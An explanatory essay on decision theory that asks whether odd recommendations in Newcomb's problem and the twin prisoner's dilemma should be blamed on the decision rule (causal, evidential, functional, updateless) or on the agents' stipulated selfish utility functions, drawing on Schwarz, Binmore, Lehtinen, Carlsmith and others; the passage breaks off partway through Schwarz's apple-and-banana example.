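# Utility functions or decision theories: where to aim objections in Newcomb and prisoner's dilemma cases

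## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the two possible targets

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is uncertain what will result from her choice. Most work in the field assumes that she has beliefs and desires, and a rule for choosing an act based on them. In ordinary decisions, the leading rules usually recommend the same act. They recommend different acts in a small group of cases where something she cares about is correlated with her choice but not caused by it. For example, somebody may have predicted what she will do, or a copy of her may be making the same decision in another room.

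Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are the best-known members of that family. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without settling it, and mostly about the decision rule. But both cases also stipulate what the agent wants. If a recommendation looks strange, that stipulation could be at fault just as easily as the rule, and in the twin case the stipulation is rather odd.

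### What goes into a recommendation

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, illustrates the parts of a decision problem with a small example. A walker finds a mushroom. She is 80 per cent confident that it is a paddy straw, which tastes good, and 20 per cent confident that it is a death cap, which would kill her. Her *options* are to eat it or to leave it. The *states* are the ways the world might be that determine what each option leads to. Here, the mushroom is either a paddy straw or a death cap. Her *beliefs* are the probabilities she gives to the states. The possible *outcomes* are a good meal, hunger and death. Her *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how much she values it: +1 for the meal, −1 for hunger and −100 for death.

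To decide what to do, she also needs a *decision theory*, a rule for identifying the rational option given her options, beliefs and utility function. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has an expected utility of −1, so she should leave it.

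Whether she should eat the mushroom depends on her probabilities, her utilities and her decision rule together. If her probability for a death cap drops below about 2 per cent and nothing else changes, she should eat. She should also eat at the original odds if she is starving, so that hunger has a utility of −30 rather than −1, because −19.2 is greater than −30. With the original utilities and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death cap, eating has an expected utility of about 0.9, so she should eat if she maximises expected utility. If she instead follows the rule "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad", she should go hungry.

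Utility here covers anything an agent cares about, not only her own interests. She can assign high utility to a stranger's survival, and Schwarz sees nothing wrong with that. But the model requires the outcomes to specify everything that matters to her. A prisoner's dilemma table that lists only her own years in prison is therefore complete only if she cares about nothing else. For a prisoner who cares about her partner, Schwarz redraws the table with both prisoners' sentences in every cell. He also separates the question of what she should do, given what she wants, from the question of what she should want.

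One option *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world, and weakly dominates it if it never does worse and sometimes does better. An agent with a dominant option seems able to choose without considering probabilities, but this is safe only if the states are independent of the options. Consider a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. Followers of *evidential decision theory* (EDT) and *causal decision theory* (CDT) disagree about which kind of independence is needed. EDT's followers require probabilistic independence, which means that learning what the agent does doesn't change the probability of any state. CDT's followers require causal independence, which means that what the agent does has no influence on the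 state.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice, put the million in B if and only if it forecast that she would take only B, and left. The agent wants only to get as much money as she can.

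| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom row is better by $1,000, so taking both boxes dominates. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright draw a second table for the same boxes and payoffs, with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Here, taking one box yields $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while taking both yields $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither option dominates. Since the predictor is nearly always correct, the first column has nearly all the probability, and taking one box looks far better.

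EDT turns the second way of looking at things into a formula. For an option *a* and states *s*,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the agent's probability for *s* on the supposition that she learns she has done *a*. Armendt gives Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 as the source of the formula. Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility, and at 99 per cent accuracy the two options come out as follows:

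- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

This does not require a nearly perfect predictor. Schmidtz and Wright use one who is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

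CDT uses a different probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × u(a, s)

The term P(a □→ s) is the agent's probability that *s* would be the case *if she were to do a*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed something of this kind in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked it out in print in 1978. Lewis had his own version, in which the agent averages over full hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts. For Newcomb's problem the versions agree. The predictor has finished, so nothing the agent does now makes a difference to the forecast, and P(a □→ s) is simply P(s) whichever option she considers. Call her probability that B is full *p*. Then:

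- One box: 1,000,000 × p
- Two boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only B for every value of *p*. According to the causal theorist, making the predictor infallible would not help the one-boxer either, because an agent who takes only B and finds the million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends a rival to both theories, presents the two formulas in the same notation. The utility function has the same symbol and meaning in both, and only the probability differs.

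People on each side tend to find their own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly all those who took one box left with a million, nearly all those who took two left with a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join. Two-boxers ask her to imagine a friend who has seen inside B and wants her to get as much as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether B is empty or full, so the agent knows what the advice would be even without such a friend. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxers' reply to the one-boxers' argument, which is that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Similarly, two-boxers say, the one-boxers left with more because they were offered a better pair of boxes.

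I don't think either argument is likely to persuade someone who already finds the other compelling. Both sides accept the stipulation that the agent wants money and is right to pursue it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the second case the predictor's place goes to a copy of the agent. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, tells it like this. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year, for obstructing justice. If one confesses and the other does not, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets ten years. And, Schwarz adds, "Neither cares about what happens to the other." Twinky's own years in prison are therefore all that her table needs to show:

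| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky confesses | 5 years | 0 years |
| Twinky stays silent | 10 years | 1 year |

Under CDT, Twinky should confess. The two prisoners decide separately, so her choice has no effect on her clone's. If *p* is her probability that the clone confesses, she expects 5p years in prison if she confesses and 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p years if she stays silent. Confessing dominates because it saves her 1 + 4p years, which ranges from one year if the clone is sure to stay silent to five if the clone is sure to confess. The clone, being a copy, reasons the same way, and each of them serves five years.

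An EDT agent takes into account that the other prisoner is her copy. She should be certain that the copy will do whatever she does, so she expects five years if she confesses and one year if she stays silent, and she therefore stays silent. The copy need not be exact, although the similarity matters more here than the predictor's accuracy did in Newcomb's problem. With Schwarz's sentences, silence wins if Twinky is more than about 71 per cent confident that the other prisoner will do as she does. His textbook has a milder version, with eight years in place of ten and a partner who matches the agent's choice with 80 per cent probability. In that version, the expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing.

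The twin prisoner's dilemma clearly resembles Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in 1979 that they are the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin case uses Newcomb's payoffs. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

They also offer a third way of reasoning about it, *functional decision theory* (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work properly and both are adding 6288 and 1048, it makes no sense to imagine one showing 7336 and the other showing something else. Twinky and her clone are running the same procedure on the same problem. So when Twinky, following FDT,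 considers confessing, she considers a world in which that procedure yields "confess" in both cells. When she considers silence, she considers silence in both cells. She stays silent because one year in prison is better than five. In Newcomb's problem, the second calculator is the predictor's model of the agent, so by the same reasoning an agent following FDT takes one box.

EDT and FDT agree in these two cases, but not in all cases. Suppose that smoking did not cause cancer, and that a lesion caused both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. On the usual reading of EDT, an agent who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent would smoke. The lesion does not contain a model of her or run her decision procedure, so she treats it as fixed, as a CDT agent would.

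FDT has to consider what would happen if a procedure that in fact yields "silent" on a given input yielded "confess" instead. This is impossible, because the procedure's output on that input is a matter of logic. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such suppositions exists and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz is more critical of it than they are. In the twin case, though, it is clear what FDT is meant to recommend.

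*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is a close relative. An agent who follows it works out which *policy*, meaning a full plan of what to do on each thing she might observe, looked best before she observed anything. She then sticks to that policy, even if another act looks better given what she has seen. This makes no difference in the standard Newcomb problem or the twin dilemma, because the agent observes nothing before she chooses. It matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills B only if it forecasts that the agent, seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. Before she looks, the policy of leaving it has an expected value of about $990,000, and the policy of always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. An updateless agent who sees two full boxes therefore leaves the $1,000, while agents who follow CDT or EDT take both boxes.

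### Neither cares about the other

If the prisoners are ordinary accomplices, stipulating that neither cares about the other simply means that both are selfish. The stipulation is harder to interpret if they are exact copies of each other. Some vocabulary from the study of beliefs about oneself helps explain what it means in that case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells an example from the philosopher John Perry. Two hikers, John and David, are together when a bear attacks John. Both believe that a bear is attacking John, and they can agree on every other fact about the scene. Yet John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. John believes that *he himself* is under attack, a belief that David lacks and that no further detail about the bear or the path would give him.

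An *uncentred history* is a complete account of what happens in the world. A *centred history* adds a marker for which individual in it is you. The hikers' afternoon is one uncentred history and at least two centred ones, one with the marker on John and one with it on David. Philosophers more often speak of centred *worlds*. In *Self-Location and Other-Location*, Ninan (2013) describes the contrast, which comes from Lewis, as one between ways the universe might be and ways an individual might be.

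Perry's point was about belief, but the same distinction applies to what people value. Suppose each hiker cares only about what happens to himself. Then the same afternoon is dreadful if the marker is on John and tolerable if it is on David. This is *indexical selfishness*, which means valuing only what happens to the individual you find yourself to be, and not what happens to your copies. An indexically selfish utility function has to assign utilities to centred histories.

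In ordinary life, John could more or less do without the marker and simply want John to be safe, because he knows that he is John and there is only one of him. This stops working with copies. Suppose Twinky's utility function refers to her as "the original prisoner" and counts only the original's years in prison. Her clone, an exact psychological copy, would have the same utility function, so she would care about the original's sentence and not at all about her own. It would then be false that neither prisoner cares about the other. If they share one set of values and neither cares about the other, those values have to contain something like "me", which picks out a different person in each cell.

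One outcome in the table is the history in which the prisoner in the left cell confesses and goes free while the prisoner in the right cell stays silent and gets ten years, although exact copies will not split like this. A utility function over uncentred histories gives this history a single number. That number might reflect both sentences added together, or the left prisoner's alone, but it cannot favour whichever of the two the agent turns out to be. An indexically selfish function, counting each year in prison as −1, gives the history 0 with the marker in the left cell and −10 with the marker in the right.

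Humans seem to have values of this kind, at least in part. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asks in *Where do selfish values come from?* how that could be, given that nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. UDT's utility function takes uncentred histories as input, and Dai writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that the theory thereby assumes the agent has no indexical values. So at least one decision theory restricts what its followers may care about, which makes the line between rule and values less clear than it seemed in the mushroom example.

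### The rule or the values

A reader might think something has gone wrong when Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison but could have had one year apiece. The recommendation to confess follows from CDT together with Twinky's indexically selfish values, so the reader can reject either the decision theory or the values. If Twinky keeps the selfish values Schwarz gives her but reasons by EDT or FDT, she stays silent. She also stays silent under CDT if she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, because silence is then the dominant option, as Schwarz points out. This second change requires no new theory of rational choice.

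Either change, to the prisoners' decision theory or to their selfish utility functions, gets both of them out after a year. So the feeling that they should not have confessed is not enough to decide whether to give up CDT or selfishness.

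## The case for taking the utilities as given and faulting only the decision theory

Decision theorists usually look for the fault in the decision rule. They accept the agent's utility function as part of the case and ask what someone who wants those things should do. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they argue that selfish twins should cooperate, as does Schwarz when he argues that Twinky should confess. Neither verdict depends on whether the twins are right to be selfish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, remarks in passing that people in the field don't generally object to utility functions.

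People have at least three reasons for taking the utilities as given and faulting only the decision theory, and these are easily confused. One is that the agent's values are part of the thought experiment. Another, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, is that rationality does not govern what people ultimately want. Some economists and decision theorists give a more technical reason, which is that a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences and so contains nothing to criticise. This technical reason also creates a problem for anyone who wants to fault the decision theory.

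### Values as part of the story

A thought experiment in decision theory is a bit like a controlled experiment. Its author fixes the options, probabilities and utilities, then asks which option is rational. If two theories give different answers, the difference must come from the theories. Replying that Twinky ought to care about her clone changes her utilities, and therefore changes the case. The blogger Heighn objects on this ground to attempts to answer the twin case by altering the prisoners' values.

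This seems right as far as it goes. A student told to assume that a coin is fair in an exam question cannot answer that real coins are slightly biased. But a stipulation only settles which question we are answering, and doesn't show that selfishness towards a copy is sensible. We could equally well hold CDT constant and vary the utilities, and then the difference in the recommendations would come from the utilities.

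Stipulating the agents' utilities also does not guarantee that readers will use them. When people hear that two prisoners will serve five years each and could have served one, they may add up the sentences and think that ten years in total is worse than two. Neither Twinky nor her clone cares about the total. A reader who reacts to it has unknowingly substituted a different utility function, so her reaction is no evidence against CDT. A critic of CDT therefore needs a version of the case in which one selfish agent has grounds for complaint on her own behalf.

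### Hume and the slogan

Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On his view, a walker in the woods can learn through reason that her mushroom is a death cap, or that eating it is a poor way to stay alive, but not that she is mistaken to want to stay alive.

Many economists hold a milder version of this view. Gintis (2005) introduces a symposium on experiments in which people cared about the other players' payoffs as well as their own. The paper defends what Gintis calls the "thin" concept of rationality, which requires only that an agent's preferences over its options are consistent.

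On LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion of UDT took place, the corresponding slogan is that the utility function is "not up for grabs". The usual explanation is that decision theory helps an agent to win but doesn't specify what counts as winning. One member thought the slogan was back to front, since people are free to have whatever utility function they like. Another answered that a utility function, like a prior probability, is part of the problem statement, so the agent can't change it. This second member was defending the practice by stipulation. Unlike the usual explanation, that defence doesn't apply when we ask about ourselves, because nobody has stipulated what we want.

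If the Humean is right, someone can object to Twinky's selfishness on moral grounds but can't call it irrational. The Humean makes exceptions for stated desires that don't reflect what an agent actually wants and for desires that are inconsistent with each other. So a critic who thinks the fault lies in indexical selfishness would have to show that it is incoherent or that people don't have it on reflection, not just that it is unattractive.

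The Humean view also makes the prisoner's dilemma harder to dismiss as a problem for selfish people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes, a group whose members each rationally pursue their goals, selfish or not, may do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them individually. Two doctors might both happily go to prison for their patients but care about different patients. A dilemma between them can have exactly the structure of Twinky's, with lives saved in place of years of freedom. Generosity removes the dilemma only if it makes the players' goals sufficiently alike. This gives some support to people who would rather examine the decision rule, since changing what the agents want may just move the problem to another pair of agents.

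### Utilities as a record of preferences

The technical reason for leaving utilities alone comes from the way theorists construct them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who ranks *lotteries*, which are gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. They imposed conditions on the ranking that amount to these four:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
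- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to one with the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

If her ranking satisfies all four, there is a function *u* such that, for any lotteries L and M,

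L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ L(x) × u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) × u(x)

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome *x* in lottery L. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale.

In Twinky's case, we can assign freedom a utility of 0 and ten years in prison a utility of −10. The utility of five years then depends on which gamble between those two outcomes she finds exactly as bad as five years for certain. If that gamble has a 50 per cent chance of ten years, the utility of five years is −5. If she dreads a certain five years so much that she would accept up to a 70 per cent chance of ten years to avoid it, the utility is −7. In either case the number represents how she ranks gambles and does not measure an amount of misery that explains the ranking.

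Leonard Savage extended the method in 1954 to agents who are not given probabilities. In his framework, an act determines a consequence for each possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts meet his consistency conditions, a theorist can derive from them a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and the agent chooses as though she were maximising expected utility.

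This appears to protect the utility function well, because an objection to the numbers is an objection to the ranking behind them, and the ranking only has to be consistent. But it is then hard to hold utilities fixed while the decision theory varies, because the theorist needs a decision rule to infer utilities from choices, and different rules can yield different utilities from the same choice. Suppose a woman takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and we know that she trusts the predictor. If we assume that she follows EDT, her choice is consistent with caring only about money. If we assume that she follows CDT, she must care about something else too, perhaps about not looking greedy, because she gave up $1,000 whatever was in the opaque box.

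We could instead find out what the agent wants outside Newcomb's problem, by offering her ordinary gambles where no one has predicted anything and the decision theories agree, and then apply the resulting utilities to Newcomb's problem. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that she values money the same way in both settings, and how freely a theorist may redescribe outcomes is itself disputed.

FDT has a further problem, because it may lack a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's that ties its decision rule to conditions on preference. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the philosopher James Joyce's theorem for CDT can be adapted to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it. When an agent makes one of FDT's mathematically impossible suppositions, she remains certain of the arithmetic that rules it out. Her probabilities under that supposition are therefore incoherent, and Joyce's theorem requires coherent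 ones. Without its own theorem, FDT would have to take its utilities from some other account. That is easy enough for an FDT theorist who thinks utilities measure how much an agent cares about things, but harder for one who thinks they only record preferences.

### Binmore's prisoners

The economist Ken Binmore has taken the representational view further than most. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes him at length to criticise him. Binmore separates *modelling* a game from *analysing* it. The modeller writes down the players, their strategies and their payoffs, and the payoffs must include everything that motivates the players. If Adam feels sorry for Eve, or has promised her something, his payoffs must reflect that. The analyst then works out what the players will do, and may not add new motives.

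Lehtinen agrees with that much, and so do most game theorists. The controversial step concerns where the numbers come from. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lehtinen uses, Adam and Eve each choose "dove" (cooperate) or "hawk" (defect). Adam's payoff is 3 if both play dove and 2 if both play hawk. If only one plays hawk, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 1. Binmore's account of how Adam's numbers got there goes like this:

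1. Ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen dove. He would choose hawk, so we write a larger number for hawk against dove than for dove against dove.
2. Ask what he would do if he knew that Eve had chosen hawk. Again he would choose hawk, so we write a larger number there too.
3. His choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve. If he is consistent, he will therefore choose hawk whatever he guesses about her.

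Binmore thinks hawk has the greater utility because Adam would choose it, so it is nonsense to say that Adam chooses hawk because its utility is greater. It follows that if a player willingly chooses dove, the game was never a prisoner's dilemma and whoever wrote down the payoffs got them wrong.

If Binmore is right, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is never rational, and any argument that it is must contain a mistake. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the analysis of the game trivial. He recalls silently replying "I am not everybody; I am just me" when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved as he did.

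Binmore calls the argument that matters most for Twinky the *fallacy of the twins*. According to this argument, two rational people with the same problem will reach the same decision, so the only possible outcomes are that both play dove or both play hawk. Each prefers that both play dove, so each should play dove. Binmore accepts that rational players will choose alike, but thinks that they will both play hawk. He thinks the mistake is to assume that if Adam changed his mind, Eve would change hers with him, because players in a game choose independently. If something did force Adam and Eve to match, it would be correct to pick the better of the two matching outcomes, but they would no longer be playing the prisoner's dilemma.

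This is a good reply to somebody who thinks that two strangers should cooperate merely because both are rational. It is less clear what it shows about exact copies. Twinky and her clone choose independently in the causal sense but not in the probabilistic one, and followers of CDT and EDT disagree about which sense matters. Saying that the twins aren't in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't settle whether Twinky should confess.

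Amartya Sen had already challenged the link between choice and preference on different grounds in the 1970s, when he distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. A person acts from sympathy when she helps someone because his suffering makes her own life worse, and from commitment when she does what she thinks she ought to do even though she expects to be worse off for it. A prisoner could want, more than anything, to go free while her partner serves ten years, and still stay silent because she believes informing is wrong. According to Sen, her silence shows that something besides her ranking of the outcomes guides her choice, and isn't evidence that she ranks them differently from any other prisoner.

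Binmore's answer is that commitment belongs in the payoffs, like everything else. A modeller can always put it there by lowering the number for any outcome in which the prisoner informs. But then the number no longer measures what she hopes will happen to her. It only reproduces her behaviour, however she reasons. Sen gives the example of a polite dinner guest who leaves an apple in the fruit bowl when it is the last one, but takes that same apple if there are two. No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" generates both choices. Binmore can restore consistency by treating the last apple as a different outcome, but he has to know about the guest's manners before he can see that he should.

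The philosopher Daniel Hausman's more basic criticism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the walker eats a death cap that she takes for a paddy straw, she hasn't revealed that she prefers death to hunger. Lehtinen draws on a 2000 paper by Hausman that separates the claim that choices define preferences, which would let economists do without the notion of preference, from the claim that choices are evidence of preferences. Lehtinen argues that in a game the first claim is impossible and the second misleading. If the players' choices defined the payoffs, there would be nothing left to analyse once the modeller had finished. Adam also never chooses between both players playing dove and both playing hawk, because he controls only his own move. His play therefore can't reveal how he ranks those two outcomes, and the dilemma depends on his preferring the first.

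Lehtinen also finds a gap between Binmore's second and third steps. When Adam knows what Eve has done, he faces a one-person decision problem with two certain outcomes, but when he plays the game he doesn't know what she has done. Binmore has therefore changed the game during the analysis, which he himself forbids. To get from the two hypothetical choices to the real one, Binmore needs the principle that a rational player chooses a dominant option. Lehtinen finds that principle compelling, so he agrees that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should choose hawk. But he insists that it is a principle of rational choice and can't follow from a definition of payoffs.

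Suppose that Twinky, in the twin case, follows EDT and cares only about her own sentence. If she learned what her clone had done, she would confess either way, so she passes both of Binmore's tests for being in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet when she doesn't know, she stays silent, because her own choice is then her best evidence about the clone's. So her cooperation isn't a sign that her payoffs leave out a motive. Binmore could call her inconsistent, but that would be a criticism of her decision theory, and he would have to argue for it.

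### Carlsmith's software twins

Carlsmith's version of the twin case makes it easier to object on behalf of a single selfish agent. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and expose both systems to exactly the same inputs. Each can then either send a million dollars to the other (cooperate) or take a thousand dollars for itself (defect).

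Carlsmith asks his readers to imagine a whiteboard in the agent's room and another in its copy's. Whatever the agent writes on its own board also appears on the copy's. It couldn't make the boards differ even if somebody offered it ten million dollars to do so. The agent can therefore rule out the outcomes in which one system cooperates and the other defects. It will receive a million dollars if it cooperates and a thousand if it defects. Carlsmith thinks an agent that wants money would be crazy to defect.

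He then looks at the figures that a CDT agent would use. Let the agent begin with 99 per cent confidence that its copy will defect:

- Cooperate: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Defect: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Defecting comes out $1,000 ahead, as it would at any other level of confidence. But an agent that cooperates should expect $1 million, not $10,000, because its copy will cooperate too. The agent is comparing its options using forecasts it knows are wrong.

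This argument doesn't depend on the agent caring about its copy. The million that Carlsmith wants it to secure is its own, so a reader can agree with him without counting the copy's winnings. In a variant, the twins wear different colored hats, so each knows which it is, and the authorities have changed the copy's values so that it wants to create paperclips, while the original wants to create flourishing utopias. Carlsmith thinks the original should still cooperate if the two choices are strongly enough correlated and mutual cooperation is good enough. An agent that wants utopias has no reason to be pleased when its copy gets paperclips, so concern for the copy can't explain why it should cooperate. If Carlsmith's verdict is right, the fault lies with CDT.

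Defenders of CDT can answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that an agent that cooperated and received its million would have had $1,000 more if it had defected. Carlsmith accepts that this is true on the causal reading of "would have", and he admits that he has no especially deep response. He is also not much attached to the word "rational". He thinks two-boxing and one-boxing are rational in different senses of the word, and he is interested in which one to choose.

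Another objection appeals to determinism. Suppose the program will in fact defect on these inputs. Then it is as impossible for both systems to cooperate as it is for one to cooperate while the other defects. If Carlsmith may rule out the mixed outcomes because they can't happen, someone could rule out mutual cooperation for the same reason, and the agent would have nothing left to choose. His reply relies on *compatibilism*, the view that a person can choose freely even though the past determines what she will choose. As far as the agent knows, it may either cooperate or defect, but it already knows that its copy will do the same.

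That reply seems to work, but only for someone who thinks that an agent should choose by what it would expect on learning its own choice. This is close to the idea behind EDT, and a committed causal theorist will not accept it. The case does add an unusually strong intuition, and the agent's selfishness plays no suspicious part in it. Carlsmith notes that the intuition weakens as the copy becomes less exact. It is strongest when the copy would match whatever the agent did, for whatever reason.

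### Who ends up better off

Supporters of FDT want a firmer basis than intuition, so they appeal to results. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents achieve more utility. With their payoffs in the twin dilemma, two FDT agents get a million dollars each, while two CDT agents get a thousand each. All four want money equally and have accurate beliefs about their situation. They differ only in their decision rule, so the rule seems to be responsible for the CDT agents getting $999,000 less each. If the argument works, it faults CDT without relying on what seems crazy.

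Schwarz objects that which decision theory does better depends on how we measure success. In one of his cases, a blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and mostly leaves the others alone. Suppose he demands $10,000, exposure would cost the victim the equivalent of $100,000, and he approaches 99 per cent of those who would pay and 1 per cent of those who would refuse.

| | Average loss among all such people | Loss among those he blackmails |
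|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Would refuse | $1,000 | $100,000 |

FDT agents refuse and are much better off by the first column, while CDT agents pay and are much better off by the second. Refusing looks absurd in Schwarz's own case because the victim can escape ruin for a single dollar. But on the figures above, an FDT agent would refuse so small a demand only if the blackmailer approached fewer than about one refuser in 100,000.

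Both columns are in dollars and reflect the same values, but they differ in whom they compare. Schwarz prefers the second column because he thinks a rule should do well in decision problems regardless of how those problems arose. He grants that in a population of purely selfish agents, those who follow FDT often do better on average, and he admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare decision theories only on fair problems. As Schwarz quotes them, these are dilemmas in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in such problems. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome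 also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent has no control over. He finds a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

He also gives a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse on any sensible count. In *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", his father would probably have had no children, and he himself would probably not exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable. A man who follows CDT recognizes that he already exists, so he has no children and leads a better life.

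A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the situations in which FDT does worse are nearly all impossible, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never approaches someone who would refuse, and a family that always follows FDT would need a first ancestor who had children for no reason. Schwarz answered that he meant predictors who are reliable but fallible, and fathers who probably chose as their sons do, which makes the cases possible. The reader had anticipated this answer and argued that with fallible predictors the bad situations are rare and FDT still does better on average. The table shows that this can be correct for blackmail, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which it is correct for Procreation.

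Clifton and a co-author, who both work on AI safety, reach a similar conclusion about "winning" more generally. They consider several things the word might mean, including good results in the long run, a good record so far, and agreement with our intuitions about what to do. They think none of these offers much guidance. Records and long-run guarantees help only if the agent has reason to think that future problems will resemble past ones. Someone who favours a theory because she feels strongly that refusing a blackmailer "wins" is relying on a judgement about the case, and they cite Caspar Oesterheld for the point that such judgements are not objective performance metrics.

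Each theory has its own way of estimating how well an act does. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's followers score an option by the average winnings of those who choose it, while CDT's followers score it by what each person would have received by choosing it, given what was already in the boxes. Agreeing on the utility function doesn't solve this underlying problem, because both scores are already in dollars.

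A less partisan test may be available, since Clifton and the co-author grant that it is bad to take a series of actions when one is certain that another series would have been better. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) mention the familiar complaint that causal theorists tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money, then construct a stronger objection, a *diachronic Dutch book* against CDT. This is a sequence of deals over time that the agent accepts one by one, by her own standards, but that together guarantee her a loss. She could have declined every deal and kept her money, which is what she wants, so we don't have to compare her with luckier people who faced other boxes.

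Even this can be disputed. Clifton and the co-author point to a view called *time-slice rationality*, on which a person today and the same person tomorrow are separate decision-makers. Today's self should bind tomorrow's if she can. If she can't, tomorrow's self has no duty to carry out the plan, and a loss spread across the two of them doesn't show that either is irrational. That is a lot to accept in order to keep CDT, and many people would sooner give up the theory. But they would be relying on a principle about how a person's choices should fit together over time, which a defender of CDT can reject.

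### A desire that defeats the rule

The argument so far assumes that we can stipulate any utility function we like. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz describes a desire for which that isn't so. If decision theory places no strong constraints on ultimate desires, a person may value being practically rational, and so value maximising expected utility. She may also value *not* maximising it.

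Suppose first that this is all she wants. If one option had a higher expected utility than the others, choosing it would frustrate her only desire, so it couldn't be the best option. All her options must therefore have the same expected utility. This means she maximises expected utility whatever she does, and can never get what she wants.

It gets worse if she also likes apples. Let an apple be worth 1 to her, and let choosing an option that maximises expected utility cost her 2. She may have an apple or a banana, and the banana is worth nothing to her either way. There are three possibilities:

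- Only the apple maximises expected utility. Then it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the banana is worth 0, so the banana is better.
- Only the banana maximises expected utility. Then it is worth −2 and the apple is worth 1, so the apple is better.
- Both do. Then the apple is worth −1 and the banana −2, so the apple is better.

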